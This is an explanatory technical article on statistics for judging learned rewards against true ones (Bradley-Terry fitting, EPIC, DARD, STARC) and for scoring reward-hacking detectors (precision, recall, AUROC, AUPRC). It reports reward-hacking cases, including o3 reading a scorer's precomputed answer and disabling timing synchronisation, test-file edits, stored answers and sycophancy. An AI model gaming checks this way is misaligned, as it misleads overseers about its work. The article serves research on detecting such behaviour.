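# Statistics for comparing learned reward functions with true rewards and for validating reward-hacking detectors

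## Rewards, proxies and the statistics used to judge them

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a numerical score to the results of an AI system's actions, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The true reward is the scoring that expresses what the designers want. For most tasks nobody can write down a rule that captures this exactly, so training optimises a proxy reward instead, such as a scoring program or a second neural network fitted to human judgments. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the true reward.

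Developers with a learned reward function need to know whether it is close enough to the true one to be safe to optimise. Developers with a detector, meaning any rule, classifier or language model that flags behaviour as reward hacking, need to know how far to trust its flags. Researchers use a few standard statistics to answer both questions, and the value of each statistic depends on the sample of behaviour used to calculate it.

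### A cleaning robot and a coding model

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three equally, so the true reward is 1 per clean room, written [1, 1, 1]. A policy is the rule that maps situations to actions; here it is just the list of rooms the robot cleans. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects. If the owner mentions only the attic, the robot has a proxy reward of [1, 0, 0]. Under the proxy, cleaning only the attic returns 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen returns 0. Under the true reward, cleaning only the attic still returns 1, but cleaning the bedroom and kitchen returns 2. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as these two do.

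Regret is the true return lost by following one policy instead of the best available one:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward. The attic-only robot has a regret of 3 − 1 = 2. A robot that cleans the whole house has the same proxy return and a regret of 0, so the proxy score alone does not settle which robot the owner gets. Hackability and regret can also come apart. The proxy [1, 1, 0] never reverses the true order of two policies, yet a robot that skips the kitchen earns full marks under it, with a regret of 1.

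In tasks with many steps the return is a sum over time. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

the expected sum of rewards for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks later rewards. For a chatbot the usual simplification is that the prompt is the situation and the whole response is one action. The return is then the average reward of the responses.

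METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a language-model example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The task was for o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scorer timed the program and compared its output with a known correct answer. o3 wrote code that searched the running process for the answer the scorer had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the synchronisation on which the timing relied. The scorer recorded a correct and almost instant solution, although the code had not done the required computation. METR points out that, strictly speaking, o3 received no reward for its test score, but the episode is evidence that similar behaviour had been rewarded during training.

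Users are probably more familiar with less dramatic hacks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists padding answers and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Both can raise a learned reward without making the answer better.

Over-optimising a proxy differs from ordinary overfitting, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A model that over-optimises a proxy improves on the proxy even on new examples, but the proxy becomes a worse measure of the goal. Scoring fresh test prompts with the same proxy therefore does not expose the problem.

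### How a reward is learned from comparisons

Developers usually fit a reward function for a language model to comparisons. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call a popular choice for such data, turns a difference in reward into a probability of being picked:

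$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the data, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the network ranks the pair correctly and 2.13 if it ranks them the wrong way round. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against treating the result as an absolute measure.

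Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so it doesn't change the preference probabilities or the loss. The data therefore don't determine that constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. As a result, a response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another.

Fitting a reward to preference comparisons also requires substantive assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between rewards matters, and comparisons are independent and unaffected by who the annotator is. Real data often violate these assumptions. If half the annotators like short answers and half like thorough ones, the fitted reward is a compromise that may not match any annotator's preferences.

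Training then looks for a policy with a high learned reward that stays near the reference policy, the model as it was before optimisation. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the trained policy produces. It is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely give.

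### How a reward is inferred from behaviour

The reverse problem starts from a model that somebody has already trained and asks which reward would explain its behaviour. This is inverse reinforcement learning. For the objective above, Rafailov and colleagues give the best policy in closed form,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

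$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Any response that training made more likely must have scored well. Suppose training made one response four times as likely and another half as likely. The ratio between those changes is 8, so the two rewards differ by $\beta \log 8$, about 2.1$\beta$. The last term is again a constant for each prompt, and it cannot be inferred from behaviour on that prompt.

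The formula holds for an optimal policy. If training stops early, the model's implied reward differs slightly from the reward used to train it. Yu and colleagues also call the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour ill-posed, because several rewards can explain the same behaviour. In practice, the gap between the implied reward and the training reward is widest for responses that neither model produces, since samples from the two models contain no information about them.

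### Two comparisons that look alike

A claim that a reward function "matches the ground truth" can mean two unrelated things. One is that a learned reward agrees with what people want, which is evidence about whether the reward is safe to optimise. The other is that an inferred reward agrees with the reward used to train the model, which is evidence about whether the reconstruction method works.

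The notation makes it easy to confuse the true objective with its proxies. Wang and colleagues write $r^\star$ for the unobserved objective, which is what developers want. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward from a language model's behaviour and compares it with "ground-truth rewards", but its $R^*$ is a proxy reward model learned from people's preferences. In *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), the ground truth is the training reward, a toxicity scorer fitted to labelled comments.

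The robot's owner trained it on [1, 0, 0], so a faithful inferred reward is also [1, 0, 0], including its indifference to the kitchen. An inferred reward of [1, 1, 1] would be closer to the owner's wishes but would describe the robot less accurately. An inferred reward can match the training reward perfectly however much reward hacking occurs. An auditor should want the inferred reward to reproduce the training reward's flaws, because the audit is meant to find them. Beigi and colleagues ask only for a reward that explains the shift in behaviour between the two models, which is somewhat less than a perfect match.

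Joselowitz and colleagues also score their inferred rewards against toxicity labels, and this comparison can conflict with the comparison to the training reward. Wherever the training reward scores a comment wrongly, a faithful reconstruction should too, which lowers its accuracy against the labels.

### Correlation, pairwise accuracy and top-k agreement

The same statistics serve for both comparisons. Pearson correlation measures how nearly the points lie on a rising straight line when one reward is plotted against the other:

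$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, \hat R)}{\sigma_R\, \sigma_{\hat R}},$$

with $\sigma$ for standard deviation. Spearman correlation is the same quantity computed on ranks instead of values. Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward function ranks in the same order as the true reward or the human label. Top-k agreement is the share of the k truly best responses that also appear among the k with the highest learned reward.

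If four responses have true rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a learned reward scores them 1, 2, 4 and 3, Pearson and Spearman correlation are both 0.8. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so pairwise accuracy is 83%. Top-2 agreement is perfect, but top-1 agreement is zero. Choosing the response with the highest learned reward gives a true reward 1 below the maximum. If the best response's true reward were 100 instead of 4 and the learned rewards stayed the same, that choice would fall 97 below the maximum and Pearson correlation would drop to 0.27. Spearman correlation, pairwise accuracy and top-k agreement would not change.

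Pearson correlation is sensitive to the size of errors but not to the scale of the learned reward, so multiplying that reward by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. Scale does affect training, because the objective weighs reward against the KL penalty. A reward ten times too large has the same effect as a KL coefficient $\beta$ ten times too small.

Spearman correlation also leaves out the spacing between rewards. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That is true for best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, but it is less safe for policies that vary their responses. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 and learned rewards of 0, 1 and 10, so the learned ranking is perfect. A policy that always gives the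 middle response has a return of 1 under both rewards. A policy that gives the best and worst responses half the time each has a lower true return, 0.75, but a higher learned return, 5.

Pairwise accuracy counts misordering two nearly equal responses the same as ranking a harmful response above an excellent one. With human labels, it also has a ceiling below 100%. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and every pair has a true reward gap of 1, even the true reward agrees with only 73% of the labels. Top-k agreement doesn't measure how responses are ordered within the top k or below it. Its chance level is k divided by the number of responses, so agreement can be high by chance when the list is short.

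Pooling different prompts adds another complication. Two rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt lead to the same optimal policy, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, yet their correlation across prompts can be far below 1. The opposite also happens: two rewards can correlate well because both score easy prompts above hard ones, and still disagree about which response to any given prompt is better. (In tasks with many steps there is further freedom, since reward shaping can change the scores of single steps without changing which policy is best.)

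All four statistics are averages over some distribution of behaviour, which for language models usually comes from the reference policy. In the robot example, changing this distribution greatly changes the Pearson correlation between returns under the same two reward functions, [1, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 1]. If the data contain only robots that clean either the whole house or nothing, the correlation is exactly 1. Over all eight possible sets of rooms, equally weighted, it is 0.58. If the data contain only robots that clean the attic alone and robots that clean the other two rooms, it is −1.

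### The four outcomes of a detector

A reward-hacking detector can be simple. *EvilGenie* (2025), a collection of programming tasks that leave room for cheating, uses three detectors: extra tests that the coding model never sees, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. With any detector, each case falls into one of four cells. The counts here are invented.

| | Actual hack | Actually clean | Total |
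|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are hacks, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of actual hacks that the detector flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actual hacks, 80 of 170, or 47%. Recall is calculated from hacks alone and the false-positive rate from clean cases alone, but precision depends on both groups and so falls as hacks get rarer. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is a poor guide here because it is 89% for this detector and 90% for one that never flags anything.

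Sorting cases into the columns requires a definition of an actual hack. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), a judge model decides whether code is meant to pass the tests without a correct general implementation, for instance by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers. Some cases are hard to classify under such definitions. METR describes runs in which a model wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. The evaluators counted these runs as hacks but acknowledged that it was unclear whether they involved any cheating. Classifying such cases differently would move them to the other column and change every rate in the table.

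Many detectors produce a score, and the user picks the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random hack gets a higher detector score than a random clean case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect at any prevalence. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Its chance level equals the prevalence (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*), so an AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than chance when half the cases are hacks but well above chance when one in a hundred is.

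McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two in comparable form. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly drawn hack and $\mathrm{FPR}(t)$ the false-positive rate with the threshold at $t$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{clean})\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right].$$

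The division by $P(\text{score} > t)$ makes false positives near the top of the ranking count for more. Suppose ten cases include two hacks. One detector ranks the hacks first and fourth, and another ranks them second and third. Both order 14 of the 16 hack–clean pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.875. The usual estimate of AUPRC averages the precision at each hack's position. It is 0.75 for the first detector and 0.58 for the second, which ranks a clean case first.

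Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision–recall plots for unbalanced data because readers easily misjudge ROC plots. McDermott and colleagues reject the broader rule that AUPRC should be used whenever positives are rare, and argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes do the most harm. The second claim seems right. AUPRC suits a team that has time to read only the twenty most suspicious transcripts, because that team cares about the top of the ranking. If a team must catch every hack, the hacks with the lowest scores matter most to it. Neither AUPRC nor AUROC gives those hacks extra weight, so recall at the threshold the team will use is more informative.

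## EPIC and STARC: distances between reward functions

In tasks with many steps, correlation can be a misleading measure of how similar two reward functions are, however good the data. The functions can assign very different rewards to the same steps and still rank every policy in the same order, or assign similar rewards and lead to opposite behaviour. The distance measures EPIC, DARD and STARC address this by converting both reward functions to a standard form before comparing them.

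### Why the raw numbers mislead

Two simple changes to a reward function leave the ranking of policies alone. One is to multiply all rewards by the same positive number, which multiplies every return by that number. The other is potential shaping. The designer chooses a number $\Phi(s)$ for every state $s$, called its potential, and adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves:

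$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Designers use shaping to speed up learning. If the potential rises towards the goal, the agent gets feedback at every step instead of a single reward at the end. Over a whole run, whatever the agent gains from shaping on entering a state, it loses on leaving, so only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping shifts the returns of all policies equally. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any other added term changes the optimal policies for some reward in some environment.

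Suppose an agent can move freely between two states, A and B, or stay put. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward $R$ is 1 for every step that ends in B. We add shaping with a potential of 10 at B and 0 at A to both $R$ and $-R$.

| Transition | $R$ | Shaping term | $R$ + shaping | $-R$ + shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
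| B to B | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Under $R$ plus shaping, the best policy is to go to B and stay there, just as under $R$. Under $-R$ plus shaping, moving to B gives a reward of 8, but every further step in B gives −2 and leaving gives −10. An agent that starts in A and moves to B for good has a return of −10, while one that stays in A has a return of 0. So the first shaped reward leads to the same policy as $R$ and the second to the opposite one, but their correlations with $R$ over the four transitions, about 0.71 and 0.62, are too close to show this difference.

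Squared distance does worse. The mean squared difference from $R$ is 45.5 for the first shaped reward and 39.5 for the second, so the reversed reward comes out closer. Scaling causes the same problem without shaping. The mean squared difference from $R$ is 40.5 for $10R$ but only 2 for $-R$.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

The usual way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and measure the policy's true return. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) lists three drawbacks: training takes a lot of compute, a low return may be due to the training algorithm, and a high return holds only for the environment tested. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The trained agent goes to A, so the test misses the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent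 goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

Their alternative is EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison, which works on the reward functions directly. Its first step puts each reward into a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action. A high potential at $s$ lowers the reward of every transition out of $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward for leaving $s$ removes the potential. The term with $s'$ does the same for the state the agent enters, and the last term removes a constant.

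In the two-state world, under $R$ plus shaping, the average reward for leaving A is 5, for leaving B it is −5, and the overall average is 0. The canonical reward for going from A to B is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The same calculation for the other three transitions gives 0.5 for ending in B and −0.5 for ending in A. The unshaped $R$ has the same canonical form. For $-R$ plus shaping, the canonical rewards have the opposite signs.

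The second step turns the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards into a distance,

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for perfect anticorrelation. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so that problem disappears as well. The EPIC distance from $R$ is 0 for the first shaped reward and 1 for the second.

The correlation still needs a sample of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. It enters their main theorem. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be optimal policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$. The regret under $R_A$ of following $\pi_B$ is at most

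$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

$\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the rewards. $K$ is the largest ratio, over all transitions and time steps, of either policy's probability of visiting a transition to that transition's probability under the coverage distribution. If either policy visits transitions that the coverage distribution hardly includes, $K$ is huge and the bound is useless.

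Even with good coverage, the bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of plus or minus 1, returns lie between −10 and 10, so regret cannot exceed 20. With $K$ at its minimum of 1, the bound exceeds 20 when the EPIC distance is above 0.125. The theorem does show that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but experiments are needed to determine how much a distance of 0.2 or 0.3 matters.

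Gleave and colleagues ran such an experiment in a simulated maze, where an agent must steer around a wall to reach a goal. They fitted reward functions by several methods, trained a policy on each, and computed EPIC distances to the true reward on transitions from three sources: random actions, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return of trained policy |
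|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| The same, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Of the four learned rewards, those that produce good policies have smaller EPIC distances than those that produce bad ones, and the four rank in the same order with all three sources of data. The distances also separate the good rewards from the bad in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

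The researchers designed the Mirage reward to have a misleadingly small distance from the true reward. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. Random agents seldom reach that spot, and experts never go near it. On samples from either alone, Mirage has a smaller distance than any learned reward, even though a policy trained on it does about as badly as the worst policy. Only samples from a mixture of the two, which gets past the wall and then wanders, reveal the flaw. Canonical form removes shaping, but errors in places the sample doesn't reach still don't affect the distance. Gleave and colleagues comment that every black-box test of a reward has this limit, including training a policy. Training a policy did reveal the flaw in Mirage, however.

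### DARD: stay close to what can happen

EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so it needs rewards for transitions that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function gives this transition an arbitrary reward because no training example resembled the transition. EPIC then averages such rewards into the canonical form of every real transition.

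Their measure, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), replaces the random states with states that the agent could reach. It needs a model of the environment's dynamics, which may itself be learned:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is now a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ one that can follow $s'$. The second step, the Pearson distance, stays the same.

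Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on a navigation task among bouncing balls and on a simulated robot arm. They wrote a reward that equals the shaped true reward on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones. On the navigation task, using transitions sampled by taking random actions, this reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64 and its DARD distance was 0. A learned reward that produced good policies when used for training had an EPIC distance of 0.69 and a DARD distance of 0.03.

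On the robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. The reward fitted by regression led to a return of 82 and the one fitted to preferences led to 33, but EPIC gave the regression reward the larger distance (0.182, against 0.165). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064, but that gap is too small to predict that one policy would earn only about 40% of the other's return.

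Wulfe and colleagues found DARD unsuitable where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in robot control with very short time steps, because noise in the learned reward is then larger than the differences. The last term of the formula can also involve impossible transitions, since $S''$ follows $s'$ and not $S'$. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a bound on regret.

### STARC: a distance with bounds on both sides

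In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) started with the bounds and designed a measure to satisfy them. They identified three changes to a reward function that preserve the order of policies in a given environment. The first two are scaling and shaping. The third redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping the expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 for one and 0 for the other can be replaced with 5 for both. This change can also assign any value to outcomes that never occur. Two reward functions produce the same order of policies exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

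STARC, for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances with three steps. The first is to canonicalise, removing both shaping and the freedom to move payments between outcomes. One way to do this, value-adjusted levelling or VAL, picks any fixed policy $\pi$, such as random actions, and computes

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ follows the environment's real dynamics and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ from state $s$. The value function acts as a potential that cancels whatever potential the reward contained. The second step is to normalise, dividing the result by its own size so that scale drops out. The third is to measure the distance between the two normalised rewards, for instance as the ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of numbers. With Euclidean length in both of the last steps, identical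 rewards are 0 apart and opposite ones 2.

Every distance $d$ in the family satisfies two bounds. Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the returns under rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, and let $\text{range}(J_1)$ be the gap between the best and the worst return that any policy can get under $R_1$. The upper bound concerns every pair of policies for which $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$:

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \text{range}(J_1)\cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

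So if the distance is small, optimising $R_2$ can never lose more than a small fraction of what is at stake under $R_1$, wherever the optimisation starts or stops. EPIC's original theorem concerned only the two optimal policies. The lower bound says that at least one such pair of policies exists with

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\ge\; L \cdot \text{range}(J_1)\cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

A large distance therefore means that some policy change that looks harmless or good under $R_2$ greatly lowers the return under $R_1$. The constants $U$ and $L$ are positive and depend on the environment and the chosen version of the distance, but not on the rewards. Any other distance with both properties can thus differ from a STARC distance by at most a constant factor in either direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that there is little room left for improvement. This is fair for worst cases with finitely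 many states and actions, which is what they assume. But the constants can be large, so a developer can't infer from a distance of 0.1 how much regret to expect.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that EPIC has no upper bound of this form in any environment. A version of their argument works in the two-state world. The agent has two actions, "go to A" and "go to B", which always succeed. One reward function gives 1 for arriving in B and −1 for arriving in A, and the other gives the reverse, so the best policy under either is the worst under the other. Suppose both also give 10 for every failed action taken in B and −10 for every failed action taken in A, such as choosing "go to B" and landing in A. These failures never happen, so their rewards don't affect any policy's return, but EPIC's canonical form still averages over them. Over the four possible transitions, the EPIC distance between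 these opposite rewards is 0.11, and with 100 in place of 10 it is 0.011. The STARC distance based on VAL is 2, the maximum, in both cases.

EPIC does have a weaker bound, which Skalse and colleagues extended from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. It limits the loss to a constant times the distance times $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$, the overall size of the rewards. The STARC bound uses the range of returns instead of this size. The size includes rewards for transitions that never happen, so it can be enormous when the range is tiny. In the example, replacing 10 with 100 shrinks the distance about tenfold and raises the size about tenfold, so the bound barely changes and the opposite rewards do not violate it. A developer wants to know how much of the attainable reward is at risk, and only the STARC bound limits that.

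EPIC also lacks a lower bound. Suppose only one action in one state gives a nonzero reward, and that reward is 1 or 0.1 depending on the next state. Swapping the two values cannot change the ranking of policies in any environment, because each policy's return still depends only on how often and how soon it takes that action. But the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is above zero.

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distance measures on random rewards, which were not built as counterexamples. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, drew 49,152 pairs of rewards, and computed each measure's correlation with the regret between optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the VAL version of STARC. Replacing Euclidean length with the sum of absolute values raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. VAL beat EPIC's canonical form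 in 40 of the 42 combinations of the later two steps. One of their variants removed only shaping, and it did about as well as VAL when the distance gave no weight to impossible transitions. Much of STARC's advantage may therefore come from ignoring those transitions.

In larger environments, the distances are hard to estimate accurately. On the robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the VAL distance by sampling. They got 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward that added a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but an auditor who saw only the 0.90 would have thought the shaped copy was a poor reward. Skalse and colleagues say the likely cause is that the estimate sums absolute values,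 so noise can only increase it.

### The case for EPIC

STARC's bounds hold for one environment, whereas EPIC was designed not to depend on the dynamics. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so training a policy on each would suggest that they are equivalent. If the floor is slippery, the optimal policy for one of them takes a detour to avoid the edge. The EPIC distance is 0.27 in both cases, which is a useful warning for someone who fits a reward in a simulator and deploys it in a building with different floors.

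The same defence partly covers the two-state counterexample. If moves sometimes failed, both of those rewards would make B far more valuable than A, so they would be similar. The defence works when the designers deliberately chose the rewards for currently impossible transitions. When the reward is a neural network fitted to real behaviour, its values for those transitions are usually unintended, and then DARD's objection applies.

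Skalse and colleagues reply that one can compute STARC with samples from whichever environment matters, so the dependence on dynamics is no real limitation. This works if samples from the deployment environment exist. EPIC needs only a set of recorded transitions and access to the two reward functions. Gleave and colleagues got a rough estimate on a simple task in 17 seconds.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that VAL needs the value function of a fixed policy under each reward, and that computing one can take about as much work as some methods of policy learning. They consider this somewhat contradictory, since these distances were meant to avoid training policies, and they compare only EPIC, DARD and a new measure called SRRD.

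Their main concern is sparse data, so they assume that rewards are known only for the transitions in a sample, such as a log of past behaviour. In an example with eight states, they shaped a constant reward at random 1,000 times and computed EPIC's canonical value for one transition. With complete data the value was the same every time, as it should be. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. DARD's values varied less. They also tested a 20-by-20 grid where agents could move only to neighbouring squares, so fewer than 10% of all conceivable transitions occurred. There, EPIC was hardly better than plain correlation at identifying shaped copies of a reward.

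SRRD adds further averages to the canonical form, chosen so that most involve transitions the data are likely to contain. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested it by using the distance to identify which agent a reward function belonged to, in seven domains with four kinds of reward each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. For example, with hand-written rewards in the video game StarCraft II, SRRD was 76.5% accurate, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 65.5% for plain correlation.

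These results are less relevant to learned reward models than they seem. A neural network can score any transition, so its values may be unreliable but are never missing. Telling agents apart is also a different task from predicting regret, which the experiments did not measure.

### A test in which EPIC predicted nothing

Yu and colleagues state that a lower EPIC distance to the true reward indicates a better reward model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) reports a large test whose results do not fit this claim. The paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark for methods in which a language model writes a reward function as code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. The environments' designers wrote the reference rewards, which the language model never sees.

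The researchers took the best reward from each round of revision and computed its EPIC distance to the reference reward. They tested four methods on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and four tasks from the MuJoCo simulator, with ten runs per task and five rounds per run. On the robot-arm tasks, the average distances were about 0.2 for three methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the MuJoCo tasks, they were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. The rewards that the language models wrote were therefore clearly related to the reference.

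Within that range, the distance was uninformative about the trained policy's benchmark score. Their pooled rank correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on MuJoCo, although it was as strong as 0.4, positive or negative, on single tasks. Revision also did not bring the rewards closer to the reference. Of 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly in 1 and rose in 10.

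The choice of transitions may be part of the reason. The researchers sampled 1,024 transitions from a competent policy, so the distances describe agreement in states that a successful agent visits. An agent that learns from scratch spends much of its training in other states, and Mirage shows that an expert's transitions can reveal little about those. Skalse and colleagues also note that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail when the canonical form and the correlation use different distributions, as they usually do in practice. The range of rewards was also narrow, because the analysis kept only the best one from each round. In the maze experiment of Gleave and colleagues, the distances separated good rewards from terrible ones, but not good ones from each other. In their second maze, the policy trained on the true reward scored −6.6, and the one trained on the preference-based reward scored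 −5.0.

Another reason is that some rewards are easier to learn from than others, and EPIC ignores this difference because its canonical form removes shaping, which exists to help learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) cites work in which adding a constant to the potential left the optimal policy unchanged but altered the course of learning, and maze experiments in which rewards based on the shortest path worked better than rewards based on simple distance. In the bouncing-balls task of Wulfe and colleagues, a policy trained on the true reward had a return of 9.6, and one trained on a shaped copy had 12.0, both measured by the true reward, although the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0. The robot-arm policies in BIRD trained for a million steps with a deliberately modest learner, so ease of learning probably mattered a good deal.

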